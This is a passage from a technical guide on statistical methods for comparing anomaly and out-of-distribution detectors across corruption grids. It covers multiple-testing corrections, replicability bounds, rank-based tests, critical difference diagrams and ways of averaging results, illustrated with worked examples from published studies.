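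One comparison over 15 types requires 120 intervals, one for each type and one for each pair of types. Because *L* is inside a logarithm, covering all 120 makes each interval only about 52% wider than a single one would be. The researcher can then look at the results, pick the mix of corruptions that looks worst, and still make a valid statement about it. The guarantee doesn't cover groups or scores that the researcher designed after seeing the evaluation data.

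Correcting for multiple tests does not fix p values that were already wrong. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) applies the Holm correction to Wilcoxon tests between pairs of language models. Each test uses 24 combinations of dataset and window size. Results for different window sizes on the same dataset are related, so the original p values may be too small. Holm does not correct for this because it only accounts for the number of pairs.

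### The cost in power

For 60 conditions, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/60 = 0.00083, which raises the critical value of *t* with nine degrees of freedom from 2.26 to about 4.9. To be significant under the corrected t-test that Lee and colleagues used, the average lead must then be at least 2.9 times the standard deviation of the ten differences, compared with 1.34 times for a single test. If that standard deviation were 3 points, the smallest significant lead would rise from 4.0 to 8.7 points. A true difference that a single test would detect 80% of the time would meet Holm's first threshold only about 14% of the time.

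Later thresholds are less strict. After 30 rejections, the next p value only has to be below 0.0017. But the procedure reaches that threshold only if the first 30 conditions pass their stricter ones.

*ProactBench* (2026), a test of how well AI assistants help with needs that users haven't stated, shows how a stricter correction can remove significant results. The paper tested 36 correlations between pairs of benchmarks across 16 models. Six of them were between Recovery, one part of ProactBench, and an existing benchmark. Three of these six were significant without a correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and none with Holm. The paper treats this as statistical support for its view that Recovery measures something different. That goes too far, because missing a stricter threshold with 16 models is weak evidence that a correlation is absent.

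Testing fewer hypotheses is often the best way to preserve power. Testing the 12 type averages instead of the 60 conditions raises Holm's first threshold to 0.0042 and lowers the critical value of *t* to about 3.8. The researcher can then no longer make claims about individual severity levels, but few users need those claims.

### How many conditions does A really win?

Sometimes how many conditions a detector wins matters more than which ones. For such cases, Dror and colleagues use replicability analysis, which builds on work by Benjamini and Heller, to calculate a lower bound on the number of wins instead of counting significant results.

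The method tests a partial conjunction hypothesis. For *N* conditions and a chosen number *u*, the null hypothesis is that A is truly better in fewer than *u* of them. Rejecting it for *u* = 1 shows only that A is better somewhere, while rejecting it for *u* = *N* shows that A is better everywhere. With the p values sorted from *p*₍₁₎ to *p*₍ₙ₎, where the last is the largest of the *N*, the Bonferroni version is

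$$p^{u/N}=(N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}.$$

The hardest case for the test is when A is truly better in exactly *u* − 1 conditions. Even if those conditions have the smallest p values, the next smallest must come from the other *N* − *u* + 1, so the formula corrects for that many tests. The correction is valid under any dependence among the p values.

The Fisher version sets aside the *u* − 1 smallest p values and combines the rest:

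$$p^{u/N}=P\!\left(\chi^2_{2(N-u+1)}\ge-2\sum_{i=u}^{N}\ln p_{(i)}\right).$$

Several moderately small p values can add up to strong evidence here, so this version is often more powerful. It requires independent tests.

To find the lower bound, the researcher increases *u* from 1 until the p value exceeds 0.05. The bound is the last *u* before that happens. If the assumptions hold, the probability that it overstates the true number of wins is at most 5%. As with Holm, the p value for each *u* may not be lower than the one before it. The results for the eight p values in the earlier example are as follows.

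| A is better in at least | Bonferroni p value | Fisher p value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 condition | 0.008 | < 0.001 |
| 2 conditions | 0.028 | < 0.001 |
| 3 conditions | 0.048 | < 0.001 |
| 4 conditions | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 5 conditions | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| 6 conditions | 0.13 | 0.022 |
| 7 conditions | 0.13 | 0.090 |

The Bonferroni bound is three wins and the Fisher bound is six. The Bonferroni bound always matches the number of rejections under Holm, so the researcher can also name the three conditions. Under the Fisher bound, A is better in at least six conditions, but the researcher cannot name the six because they need not be the ones with the smallest p values.

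Dror and colleagues treat two datasets as independent if they share no samples and neither is a transformation of the other. The conditions in a corruption grid are not independent by this definition, because they are all transformations of the same clean images. Only the Bonferroni bound is justified for such a grid, and a claim of six wins would be too strong.

Their simulations show how much the assumption matters. In the first, two algorithms are equally good on 100 independent datasets, so every claimed win is false. Direct calculation gives a 99.4% chance of at least one false win when counting significant results, compared with 4.9% for the Bonferroni bound and 5% for the Fisher bound. The paper's simulated figures of 96.3%, 0.1% and 2.1% match the chance of two or more false wins. In the second simulation, 34 of the 100 tests are independent and the others form two groups with correlations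 of 0.2 and 0.5. The Bonferroni bound is wrong 4.6% of the time, the Fisher bound 23.4% and the simple count 94.3%.

They also reanalysed published comparisons of language-processing methods.

| Comparison | Tests | Significant at 0.05 | Bonferroni bound | Fisher bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parsing sentences, Mate against SpaCy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Parsing sentences, Mate against Redshift | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
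| Labelling parts of speech, Mimick against Char→Tag | 23 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Classifying reviews, AE-SCL-SR against MSDA | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Judging word similarity, word2vec against GloVe | 12 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

For example, Mate scored higher than Redshift in all seven genres of text, by 0.4 to 1.0 points, but only two of the leads were significant on their own. Four of the other five p values were between 0.08 and 0.10. Four p values that low would be unlikely if Mate were better in only two genres, so the Fisher version raises the lower bound on the number of genres where Mate is better to five.

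The last two comparisons reuse test data, so only their Bonferroni bounds are valid. Each of the 12 review-classification tests shares its test reviews with two others. At the stricter 0.01 level, the simple count for the review-classification comparison falls from ten to six, and the Bonferroni bound falls from six to two.

The parts-of-speech row contains an error that is easy to repeat on a corruption grid. The null hypothesis is one-sided, that Mimick is no better than its rival, but the published p values are two-sided. Mimick scored lower in seven of the 11 languages with significant differences. Holm's list of six Mimick wins includes Tamil, Basque and Indonesian, where it lost by 3.4, 1.6 and 0.5 points, so only Hungarian, Chinese and Czech remain. The Fisher bound of 16 can't be a correct count of demonstrated wins, because Mimick scored higher in only 13 of the 23 languages. The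 word-similarity list also contains one such error. A researcher with two-sided p values can avoid this by halving each p value where A leads and using 1 minus half the p value where A trails.

Dror and colleagues recommend the analysis mainly for datasets that differ in substance, such as datasets in different languages. If the datasets could just as well form one large dataset, they prefer a single overall test. By that reasoning, a bound on the number of corruption types that A wins is more useful than a bound on the number of conditions, because five levels of haze are nearly one dataset. Lee and colleagues don't publish their p values, so readers can't calculate either bound for the traffic-sign grid.

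### The objection that corrections are easy to manipulate

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue against correcting at all. They took four time series classifiers and added each of the 3,876 possible sets of four others from a pool of 19, testing every pair among the eight with Holm's correction each time. The results of the original four never changed, but the significant differences among them followed four different patterns, depending on which set was added. The most common pattern appeared with 1,876 of the sets and the rarest with 123.

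The patterns vary because Holm's threshold for a pair depends on how many other pairs it has rejected. Classifiers that are clearly better or worse than the rest produce very small p values. Holm rejects those hypotheses first, which loosens the threshold for the close pairs. When the classifiers are similar in quality, Holm rejects fewer hypotheses and the threshold stays stricter. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair from the same evidence.

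However, this manipulation works in only one direction, because adding comparisons to a Holm family can make a significant difference non-significant but never the reverse. Researchers would have to leave rivals out to claim a win, but they can add rivals to claim that their method is "not significantly worse" than the best one, which Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe as an attractive claim. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) shows the size of the effect for 22 detectors in 48 settings. With Holm's correction, the average number of detectors that the tests couldn't tell apart rose from 2.8 to 5.0. The detector Maha++ was in the top group in two settings without the correction and in eight with it.

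Benjamini-Hochberg can be manipulated in the other direction, because adding easy wins raises the p-value threshold. With 37 rejections among the 60 traffic-sign conditions, the threshold would be 0.031. Pooling them with the 95 CIFAR-10-C conditions could raise it to 0.043, and a few more traffic-sign conditions might then become significant without any new evidence about traffic signs.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also question why false wins should matter more than missed ones, since a correction reduces false wins by increasing missed ones. They prefer to control the risk for each pair, and they report uncorrected Wilcoxon p values to describe how far apart two methods are on the benchmark. This works well for a reader who cares about one pair, but badly for an author who runs 60 tests and writes about the significant ones, because false wins are overrepresented among the results readers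 see.

### Fix the family in advance and report the raw p values

Most of the instability disappears if the researcher lists the tests before seeing the results. Reporting the raw p values as well lets a reader check one pair on its own or apply a different correction. The family of tests should match the claim. If a paper names individual traffic-sign conditions as wins, the family includes all 60 conditions, even the undecided ones. A two-detector grid is less open to manipulation than a contest between classifiers because the benchmark's designers have already fixed the number of conditions.

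*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) shows why a written plan is useful. The plan named a family of tests for Holm's correction, but the original analysis code omitted it. An earlier version of the paper then used a wider family of 16 tests. The final version returns to the planned family, where no verdict changes, and keeps the wider one as an exploratory check, in which 15 of the 16 tests remain significant. Readers can see both results and tell which was planned.

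By contrast, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* states that its eight highlighted comparisons were chosen after seeing the full results. Holm's correction for eight tests doesn't account for the comparisons that were considered but not chosen, so the adjusted p values are probably too small.

Even when a family of comparisons is fixed in advance, its scope is open to judgment. *Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators* (2026) compares versions of a detector on four subsystems of a particle accelerator, with 15 training runs on each. It applies Holm to three comparisons within each subsystem and only describes the differences between subsystems, because four units are too few for a test. Correcting within each subsystem is reasonable for an engineer responsible for one of them, but someone who reads all four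 sets of results together faces a chance of up to 20% that at least one contains a false win.

A correction also covers only the tests that the researcher counted. Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien (2025), in *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, trained 11 detectors on handwritten 3s and tested whether they could pick out 8s when both digits had stripes, altered brightness or only their edges showing. They compared the best detector with the ten others, using a paired bootstrap and a Bonferroni correction at the 0.01 level. The correction covers those ten comparisons and doesn't need to cover the three corruptions, because the study pools them into one test set. Because of this pooling, readers can't tell whether the best detector leads on all three.

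That study also shows that a corrected threshold can be too small for the number of bootstrap resamples. It used 1,000 resamples and a threshold of 0.01/10 = 0.001, so a rival differs significantly from the best detector only if it beats that detector in at most one resample. Testing the three corruptions separately would have lowered the threshold to 0.00033, which is too small to measure with 1,000 resamples. Testing 60 conditions at the 0.05 level takes at least 1,200 resamples, and 100,000 would give a much more stable result.

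Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also argue that a proper correction would count every variant of a new algorithm that its developers tried and discarded. Since nobody can do this reliably, they conclude that correcting is probably fruitless. But discarded variants distort uncorrected p values just as much. If a researcher tries 20 variants that are no better than the old detector and reports the one with the lowest p value, the chance of a significant result is 64% if the tests are independent. The earlier plan for repeating the traffic-sign comparison avoids this problem by choosing settings on corruption types outside the grid.

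## Compare more than two detectors

Papers usually compare a new detector with several others. With *k* detectors there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so five detectors make 10 pairs and 12 make 66. The traditional approach ranks all the detectors together, tests whether any differ, and then identifies which pairs differ. Its main weakness is that the result for detectors A and B can depend on which other detectors are included.

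### Mean ranks and the Friedman test

The researcher ranks the detectors on each dataset or perturbation type, with 1 for the best, and averages each detector's ranks. Tied detectors each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill. The next table applies this method to the 12 detectors of unusual graphs that Lu and Yan re-ran on nine datasets, using their published AUROCs for checkpoints chosen without anomaly labels.

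| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean rank |
|---|---:|---:|
| CVTGAD | 71.1 | 4.06 |
| SIGNET | 71.6 | 4.44 |
| OCGTL | 68.8 | 5.33 |
| GOOD-D | 67.6 | 5.33 |
| InfoGraph-OCSVM | 64.7 | 5.50 |
| OCGIN | 64.8 | 6.56 |
| InfoGraph-IF | 64.1 | 6.72 |
| GraphCL-IF | 64.0 | 6.94 |
| GLADC | 63.4 | 6.94 |
| GraphCL-OCSVM | 62.9 | 7.61 |
| GLocalKD | 62.5 | 9.00 |
| GraphDE | 52.3 | 9.56 |

SIGNET has the highest mean AUROC, but CVTGAD has the best mean rank. On the COX2 dataset, SIGNET beats every other detector by at least 13 points, but its rank would be the same if it had won by 0.1 points.

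If all the detectors were equally good, their mean ranks would be close to (*k* + 1)/2, or 6.5 here. The Friedman test measures how far they spread around that value. For *N* datasets and mean ranks *R̄*ⱼ, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

Lu and Yan report 21.65 for these 12 detectors. Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 = 11 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.027. The Iman–Davenport version, which suits small samples better, converts the statistic to

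$$F=\frac{(N-1)\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F}=\frac{8\times21.65}{99-21.65}=2.24,$$

for a p value of 0.019. The result depends on how the researcher chose checkpoints and settings. The chi-squared p value was 0.0003 when the test labels chose the checkpoints, and 0.068 with default settings and no test labels.

A significant Friedman test shows that at least one detector tends to rank differently from the others, but not which one. With two detectors, the test reduces to a sign test. On the traffic-sign grid, Purview's ten wins in 12 perturbation types give mean ranks of 1.17 and 1.83 and a statistic of 5.33. The chi-squared approximation gives p = 0.021, which is too small for a grid of this size, since the exact value is 0.039.

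The Friedman test assumes that the datasets are independent. On a corruption grid, the researcher should therefore average each detector's results over the severity levels of each corruption type before ranking the detectors, so that each type contributes one set of ranks.

### The Nemenyi critical difference

To find which pairs differ, many researchers follow the Friedman test with the Nemenyi test. It calls two detectors significantly different if the gap between their mean ranks is at least the critical difference,

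$$\text{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the gap when every possible order of the detectors is equally likely. The multiplier *q* corrects for the number of pairs. At the 0.05 level it is 1.96 for two detectors, 2.73 for five, 3.16 for ten and 3.27 for 12. For 12 detectors on nine datasets,

$$\text{CD}=3.268\times\sqrt{\frac{12\times13}{6\times9}}=5.55.$$

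The widest gap in the table, between CVTGAD and GraphDE, is 5.50, just short of significance. This result depends on rounding, because the published scores have only one decimal, which leaves CVTGAD tied for second place on one dataset, DHFR. The reported Friedman statistic of 21.65 fits the data only if CVTGAD was ahead there before rounding. In that case, the gap is 5.56 and barely significant.

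No other pair reaches the critical difference. SIGNET's mean AUROC is 19 points higher than GraphDE's, but their mean ranks differ by only 5.1. A Friedman test can therefore be significant even when only one pair of detectors, or none, differs significantly.

Treating related conditions as independent makes the critical difference far too small. The critical difference for five detectors on 12 perturbation types is 1.76 ranks, but counting all 60 conditions separately would lower it to 0.79.

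### How to read a critical difference diagram

Demšar introduced the critical difference diagram in 2006 to show these results in one picture. The diagram places each detector on a line by mean rank, with a thick bar across any group in which no two detectors differ significantly. In the Nemenyi version, no bar can be longer than the critical difference. Some programs put the best detector on the left and others on the right, so readers need to check the scale's direction first.

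Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) use such a diagram in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* to compare ten drift detectors. These detectors monitor a classifier's errors and raise an alarm when the relationship between inputs and labels appears to have changed. They tested each detector with nine versions of the classifier, averaged the results, and ranked the detectors by these averages on each of 16 datasets, which gives a critical difference of 3.39 ranks. However, the 16 datasets come from one collection of real data and four generators. If datasets from the same source gave the same rankings, there would be only five independent rankings, and the critical difference would be 6.06.

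Iovine and colleagues advise readers to interpret overlapping bars pair by pair. A diagram by Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues shows why. It compares five time series classifiers on 108 datasets, with bars based on Wilcoxon tests and Holm's correction. One bar joins MultiROCKET to H-InceptionTime, and another joins H-InceptionTime to InceptionTime and ROCKET. If a bar meant equality, MultiROCKET and ROCKET would both equal H-InceptionTime and therefore each other, but no bar joins them.

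A shared bar means only that the test did not find a difference. MultiROCKET beats H-InceptionTime on 60 datasets, ties on 12 and loses on 36. Its average lead over H-InceptionTime is 1.27 points, slightly larger than its 1.19-point lead over ROCKET, which is statistically significant. The p value for the comparison with H-InceptionTime is 0.015, which would be significant in a single comparison but is above Holm's threshold of 0.0125 at that step.

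A bar joining a detector to the best one doesn't show that the two perform equally well, though authors are often tempted to write that their detector "performs on par with the best" because of it. Bars get longer with fewer datasets, so the claim is easier to make when there is less evidence. With 12 detectors on nine datasets, a bar can cover half of the rank scale from 1 to 12.

### How rivals change the verdict

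The mean rank is closely related to the win rate. A detector's rank on a dataset is 1 plus the number of rivals that beat it, with ties counted as half. If *W*ₐᵦ is A's win rate against B over the datasets, the gap between their mean ranks is therefore

$$\bar R_B-\bar R_A=(2W_{AB}-1)+\sum_{j\neq A,B}\left(W_{Aj}-W_{Bj}\right).$$

Only the first term compares A with B. The sum depends on how each of them does against everyone else.

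OCGTL, for example, beats SIGNET on six of the nine graph datasets. With only these two detectors, OCGTL's mean rank would be better by 0.33. Among all 12, SIGNET's is better by 0.89, because its results against the other ten improve its mean rank by 1.22 relative to OCGTL's.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed a more extreme case. Algorithm A scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on ten others, while B scores 80 on the first ten and 50 on the rest. When A and B are compared only with each other, the t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test all give p = 1.

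They then added three algorithms. On the first ten datasets, C, D and E all score between A and B. On the other ten, C scores below both, and D and E score above both. The mean ranks become 4 for A and 2.5 for B, a gap of 1.5 that exceeds the threshold of 1.40. The difference between A and B is now significant, although their scores have not changed. C, D and E each contribute half a rank to the gap, and the direct comparison of A with B contributes nothing.

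This can happen by accident when a paper ranks a new detector together with weakened versions of itself to study which components matter. When the rival wins, the new detector comes second, but when the new detector wins, its weakened versions may also beat the rival and push it to last place. Suppose this happens every time the new detector wins, the two detectors split 18 perturbation types evenly, and the paper includes three weakened versions. The new detector's mean rank would be 1.5 and the rival's 3. This gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference for five detectors, 1.44, so the new detector would appear significantly better.

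Adding detectors to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In the second example by Benavoli and colleagues, scores on 20 datasets follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for A and 1.5 for B, so B wins about 86% of the time. A sign test detects this difference with a power of 0.94. With C, D and E included, at means of 5, 6 and 7, the mean-rank test has a power of only 0.046 to detect the same difference, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

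The three strong algorithms almost always rank above both A and B, so they hardly affect the gap between A's and B's average ranks. But the test's formula sets the variance of that gap to *k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*), which is 1/*N* for two algorithms and 5/*N* for five. The threshold therefore rises by a factor of √5, from 0.44 to 0.98 ranks. B would need to beat A on essentially all 20 datasets to pass it, while 15 wins are enough for the sign test.

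The formula's variance assumes that every order of the detectors is equally likely. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, researchers normally run the Nemenyi test only after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption. The Nemenyi test can then produce too many false positives as well as too few true ones. Suppose A and B are equally good and a third detector always scores between them. On each dataset, the winner of the two then ranks two places above the loser instead of one. With many datasets, the Nemenyi test would declare A and B different about 10% of the time, instead of at most 5%.

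The problem also occurs with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a refinement, hidden naive Bayes, on 54 datasets. They ran the mean-rank test once with each of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers from a pool of five. The difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes was significant in seven of the ten runs. The Wilcoxon test uses only the two classifiers' own scores, so its p value was 0.0002 every time.

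### Test each pair separately

Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend a Wilcoxon or sign test for every pair of detectors, with a correction such as Holm's. They prefer Wilcoxon for its power, unless the differences are clearly asymmetric. Holm's correction controls the family-wise error rate by itself, so a significant Friedman test isn't needed first, and requiring one can only reduce the number of pairs found significant.

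With this method, the other detectors don't affect a pair's p value, but they still affect the threshold it must fall below. If the diagram of time series classifiers had included only MultiROCKET, ROCKET and H-InceptionTime, there would have been three pairs instead of ten. The threshold for MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime under Holm's correction would then have been 0.025. Their p value of 0.015 is below that, so the bar between them would have disappeared.

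### How many datasets an all-pairs comparison needs

With few datasets and many detectors, the Wilcoxon test cannot give a p value small enough to pass Holm's correction. On nine datasets, its smallest possible two-sided p value is 2/2⁹ = 0.0039. Comparing 12 detectors gives 66 pairs, so Holm's first threshold is 0.05/66 = 0.00076, and no pair can be significant whatever the scores are.

CVTGAD beats GraphDE on all nine graph datasets, by 18.8 points on average, but the difference is not statistically significant. Lu and Yan find no significant differences among 66 pairs of detectors under any of their four rules for choosing checkpoints and settings, and none among 210 pairs when they include nine newer detectors. No pair could have reached significance in either comparison, whatever the detectors scored. Lu and Yan rightly say that the tests neither distinguish individual detectors nor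 show that they are equivalent, and they base their conclusions on the sizes of the differences, bootstrap intervals and the agreement between rankings.

The next table gives the fewest datasets with which any pair could pass Holm's first threshold.

| Detectors | Pairs | First threshold | Fewest datasets |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0050 | 9 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0018 | 11 |
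| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.00076 | 12 |
| 21 | 210 | 0.00024 | 14 |

These are bare minimums. With 12 detectors on 12 datasets, the first pair can be significant only if one detector beats the other on every dataset. Even one loss by the smallest margin raises the p value to 0.00098, which is too high.

On a corruption grid, perturbation types take the place of datasets. Purview's Wilcoxon p value over the 12 traffic-sign types is 0.0024. That would meet the first threshold in a comparison of six detectors (15 pairs) but just miss it in a comparison of seven (21 pairs).

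A researcher who mainly wants to know whether a new detector beats existing ones can test fewer pairs. Comparing one detector with 11 rivals takes 11 tests, so Holm's first threshold is 0.0045. Nine datasets could be enough for a significant result if the new detector beats at least one rival on all nine. The researcher must choose that detector before seeing the results. If they picked CVTGAD afterwards because it came first, they would have to correct for the other 55 comparisons too.

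### The Multi-Comparison Matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues designed the Multi-Comparison Matrix to replace the critical difference diagram. Each cell, like those quoted earlier for ROCKET, gives the row detector's mean score minus the column detector's, the row detector's wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p value. The matrix orders detectors by mean score instead of mean rank. Adding a detector therefore adds a row and a column but doesn't change the existing cells or the order of the other detectors.

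This matrix covers four of the graph detectors, with differences in AUROC points.

| | CVTGAD | OCGTL | GraphDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SIGNET** | +0.5; 4–0–5; p = 1.00 | +2.7; 3–0–6; p = 0.91 | +19.3; 8–0–1; p = 0.008 |
| **CVTGAD** | | +2.2; 5–0–4; p = 0.65 | +18.8; 9–0–0; p = 0.004 |
| **OCGTL** | | | +16.6; 8–0–1; p = 0.020 |

SIGNET's average is higher than OCGTL's because it leads by 16 to 24 points on three datasets. It trails by 3 to 8 points on the other six. A diagram based on mean ranks would put SIGNET ahead of OCGTL and join them with a bar, but it would not show the three large wins or the six losses.

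For a paper that introduces one or two detectors, the matrix can show only those in the rows and their rivals in the columns. The software shades each cell by its mean difference and bolds it when the p value is below 0.05. The p values are uncorrected, so readers who treat bold as proof will find too many winners. With 12 equally good detectors, around three of the 66 cells would be bold by chance.

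Ordering by mean score also makes sense only if the scores share a scale. If a grid uses one metric throughout, the matrix shows more of what a user needs than the diagram does, but it takes up more space.

### Groups of leading detectors

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag inputs unlike a classifier's training data, such as pictures of house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 ways of scoring inputs. It uses statistical tests to find the group of detectors that can't be distinguished from the leader, rather than a single winner.

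The analysis first ranks the detectors in blocks, such as one training run on one dataset under one metric. If the Friedman test is significant, it compares each pair with Conover's test, which also uses mean ranks but estimates the noise from the data. Without ties, the standard error of a gap is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}\times\sqrt{\frac{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F}{(N-1)(k-1)}}.$$

The first factor is the standard error in the Nemenyi test. The second gets smaller as the rankings agree more from block to block. An algorithm then links every pair of detectors that don't differ significantly and finds the cliques. A clique is a group of detectors that are all linked to one another, with no outside detector linked to all of them.

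A worked example in the study ranks six scores by how well they identify a classifier's mistakes on CIFAR-10, using 15 blocks (three training methods with five runs each).

| Score | Mean rank |
|---|---:|
| GEN | 1.67 |
| Confidence | 2.20 |
| MSR | 3.07 |
| CTM | 3.93 |
| fDBD | 4.60 |
| Energy | 5.53 |

The Friedman statistic is 46.16, so the second factor is 0.64 and a gap of 0.87 ranks is significant. GEN and Confidence form the leading clique. MSR is excluded because it differs significantly from GEN, although its difference from Confidence is just short of significant. The appendix omits the second factor from the standard error, but the published cliques match the full formula. Under the Nemenyi test, the critical difference would be 1.95 ranks, and the leading clique would include MSR.

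Conover's threshold is lower partly because it doesn't correct for the number of pairs. The study therefore repeated its main analysis with Holm's correction. In all 48 combinations of classifier, training data and type of shift, the corrected leading clique contained every member of the original one. A correction can only make significant differences non-significant, so it can add links between detectors but never remove any, which makes this result weaker support than it sounds.

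The study is right that the check supports including the listed members but not excluding the others. The two cliques were identical in only 14 of the 48 cases. One score, NCI, was among the leaders 9 times without the correction and 17 times with it.

The leading detectors changed with the distance between the unfamiliar images and the training data. The study measured this distance with CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and sorted the datasets into near, middle and far groups.

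| Classifier | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, a convolutional network | Energy, MLS, often NNGuide | CTM, fDBD, Energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | No consistent leader | Kernel PCA reconstruction error | pNML, Residual, ViM |

Energy and MLS use the size of the classifier's outputs, while CTM and fDBD rely more on the direction of its internal activations. The study suggests that very unfamiliar images can produce unusually large activations, which Energy and MLS wrongly count as confidence. Part of the pattern on VGG-13 remains after Holm's correction, with fDBD among the leaders in nine of the 12 far cases and Energy and MLS in three.

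The pattern still rests on few datasets. The near group contains two datasets for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the far group contains only SVHN for those trained on TinyImageNet. The analysis also counts the same results under two closely related metrics as separate blocks, which is a form of pseudoreplication.

Dividing the datasets into only two groups, near and far, hid some of the leaders. For the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight detectors shared the lead on far images in the two-way split. With three groups, kernel PCA reconstruction error alone led the middle group, and Residual and ViM shared the lead in the far group. For VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10, Energy, MLS and NNGuide led both halves of the two-way split, which made distance appear irrelevant. With three groups, Energy alone led the middle group.

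The study attributes these differences to merging the middle and far groups. This is plausible, because a detector that ranks high on one group and low on the other gets a middling rank overall, close to many rivals. But the two-way analysis also left out three of the four datasets in the middle group, so the two analyses differ in their data as well as their grouping. Running both on the same datasets would show how much of the difference comes from the grouping alone.

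## Average across conditions without hiding the pattern

Researchers usually reduce a grid of results to one number per detector. On the traffic-sign grid, Purview's mean detection accuracy over the 60 conditions is 82.4% and the Mahalanobis detector's is 76.1%. In their worst conditions, Purview scores 50.2% and the Mahalanobis detector 51.3%. The detectors' ranking depends on the summary, so researchers should choose one that suits the decision they want to support.

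### What each summary measures

The plain mean averages performance over the severity levels of each perturbation type, then over the types. With *P*ₜₗ for performance on type *t* at level *l*,

$$\bar P=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}P_{tl}.$$

Michaelis and colleagues rank object detectors by this mean. They also divide it by performance on clean images to get the share of performance that survives corruption. The two measures can rank detectors differently. On everyday scenes, Cascade R-CNN scores higher than Faster R-CNN on corrupted images (a mean of 20.1 versus 18.2 in average precision, which runs from 0 to 100), but it retains slightly less of its clean performance (49.7% versus 50.2%). Cascade R-CNN is the better choice for someone who needs a detector for bad weather. The retained share is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new detector copes better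 with corruption or is just better at everything.

For anomaly detectors, the retained share makes sense only in a nuisance design, because in a target design the clean images are the normal class and there is no separate clean score to divide by. With AUROC, the chance score of 50% also has to be subtracted from both scores before dividing. In the tests by Efe and Temizel, CSAD fell from 97.7% on unaltered images to 68.1%, which is 70% of its original score but only 38% of its original lead over chance.

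Hendrycks and Dietterich use errors instead, divided by those of a baseline. With *E*ₜₗ for a classifier's error rate and *B*ₜₗ for the baseline's, the mean corruption error is

$$\text{mCE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\sum_l E_{tl}}{\sum_l B_{tl}}.$$

The relative version counts only the errors that corruption adds:

$$\text{relative mCE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\sum_l (E_{tl}-E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_l (B_{tl}-B_{\text{clean}})}.$$

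With AlexNet as the baseline, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but does better on both corruption measures, with an mCE of 73.4% and a relative mCE of 92.8%.

The geometric mean multiplies the error rates of the *T* types and takes the *T*-th root:

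$$G=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}E_t\right)^{1/T}.$$

Halving the error on any one type lowers *G* by the same proportion, whether the error falls from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. The worst condition is the one with the lowest *P*ₜₗ in the grid.

| Summary | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | Choosing a detector when all conditions are equally common |
| Mean weighted by frequency | Choosing a detector for a known mix of conditions |
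| Retained share or relative mCE | Finding out whether a gain comes from coping better with corruption |
| mCE | Comparing a new result with published ones that use the same baseline |
| Geometric mean | Comparing proportional changes in error across easy and hard types |
| Worst condition | Setting a minimum standard, or preparing for an attacker |

### An average is a set of weights

Each average of paired differences has the form

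$$\bar d_w=\sum_{c=1}^{C}w_c\,d_c,\qquad \sum_{c=1}^{C}w_c=1.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world. The plain mean therefore assumes that every condition in the grid is equally common. Users with better information can substitute their own weights. Purview's lead on the mean is not very sensitive to the mix of types. It trails on average on only two of the twelve, snow and exposure. If those two split their share of the corrupted images equally, and the other ten split the rest equally, that share would have to reach 93% before Purview's average lead disappeared.

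Related perturbation types can carry extra weight in an average, since a grid with three kinds of noise counts noise three times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how much the corruptions in ImageNet-C duplicate each other. For each pair of corruptions, they trained one network on each and a third on clean images only. The overlapping score compares how much training on each corruption helps against the other with how much it helps against itself. It is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 if the training doesn't transfer. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially.

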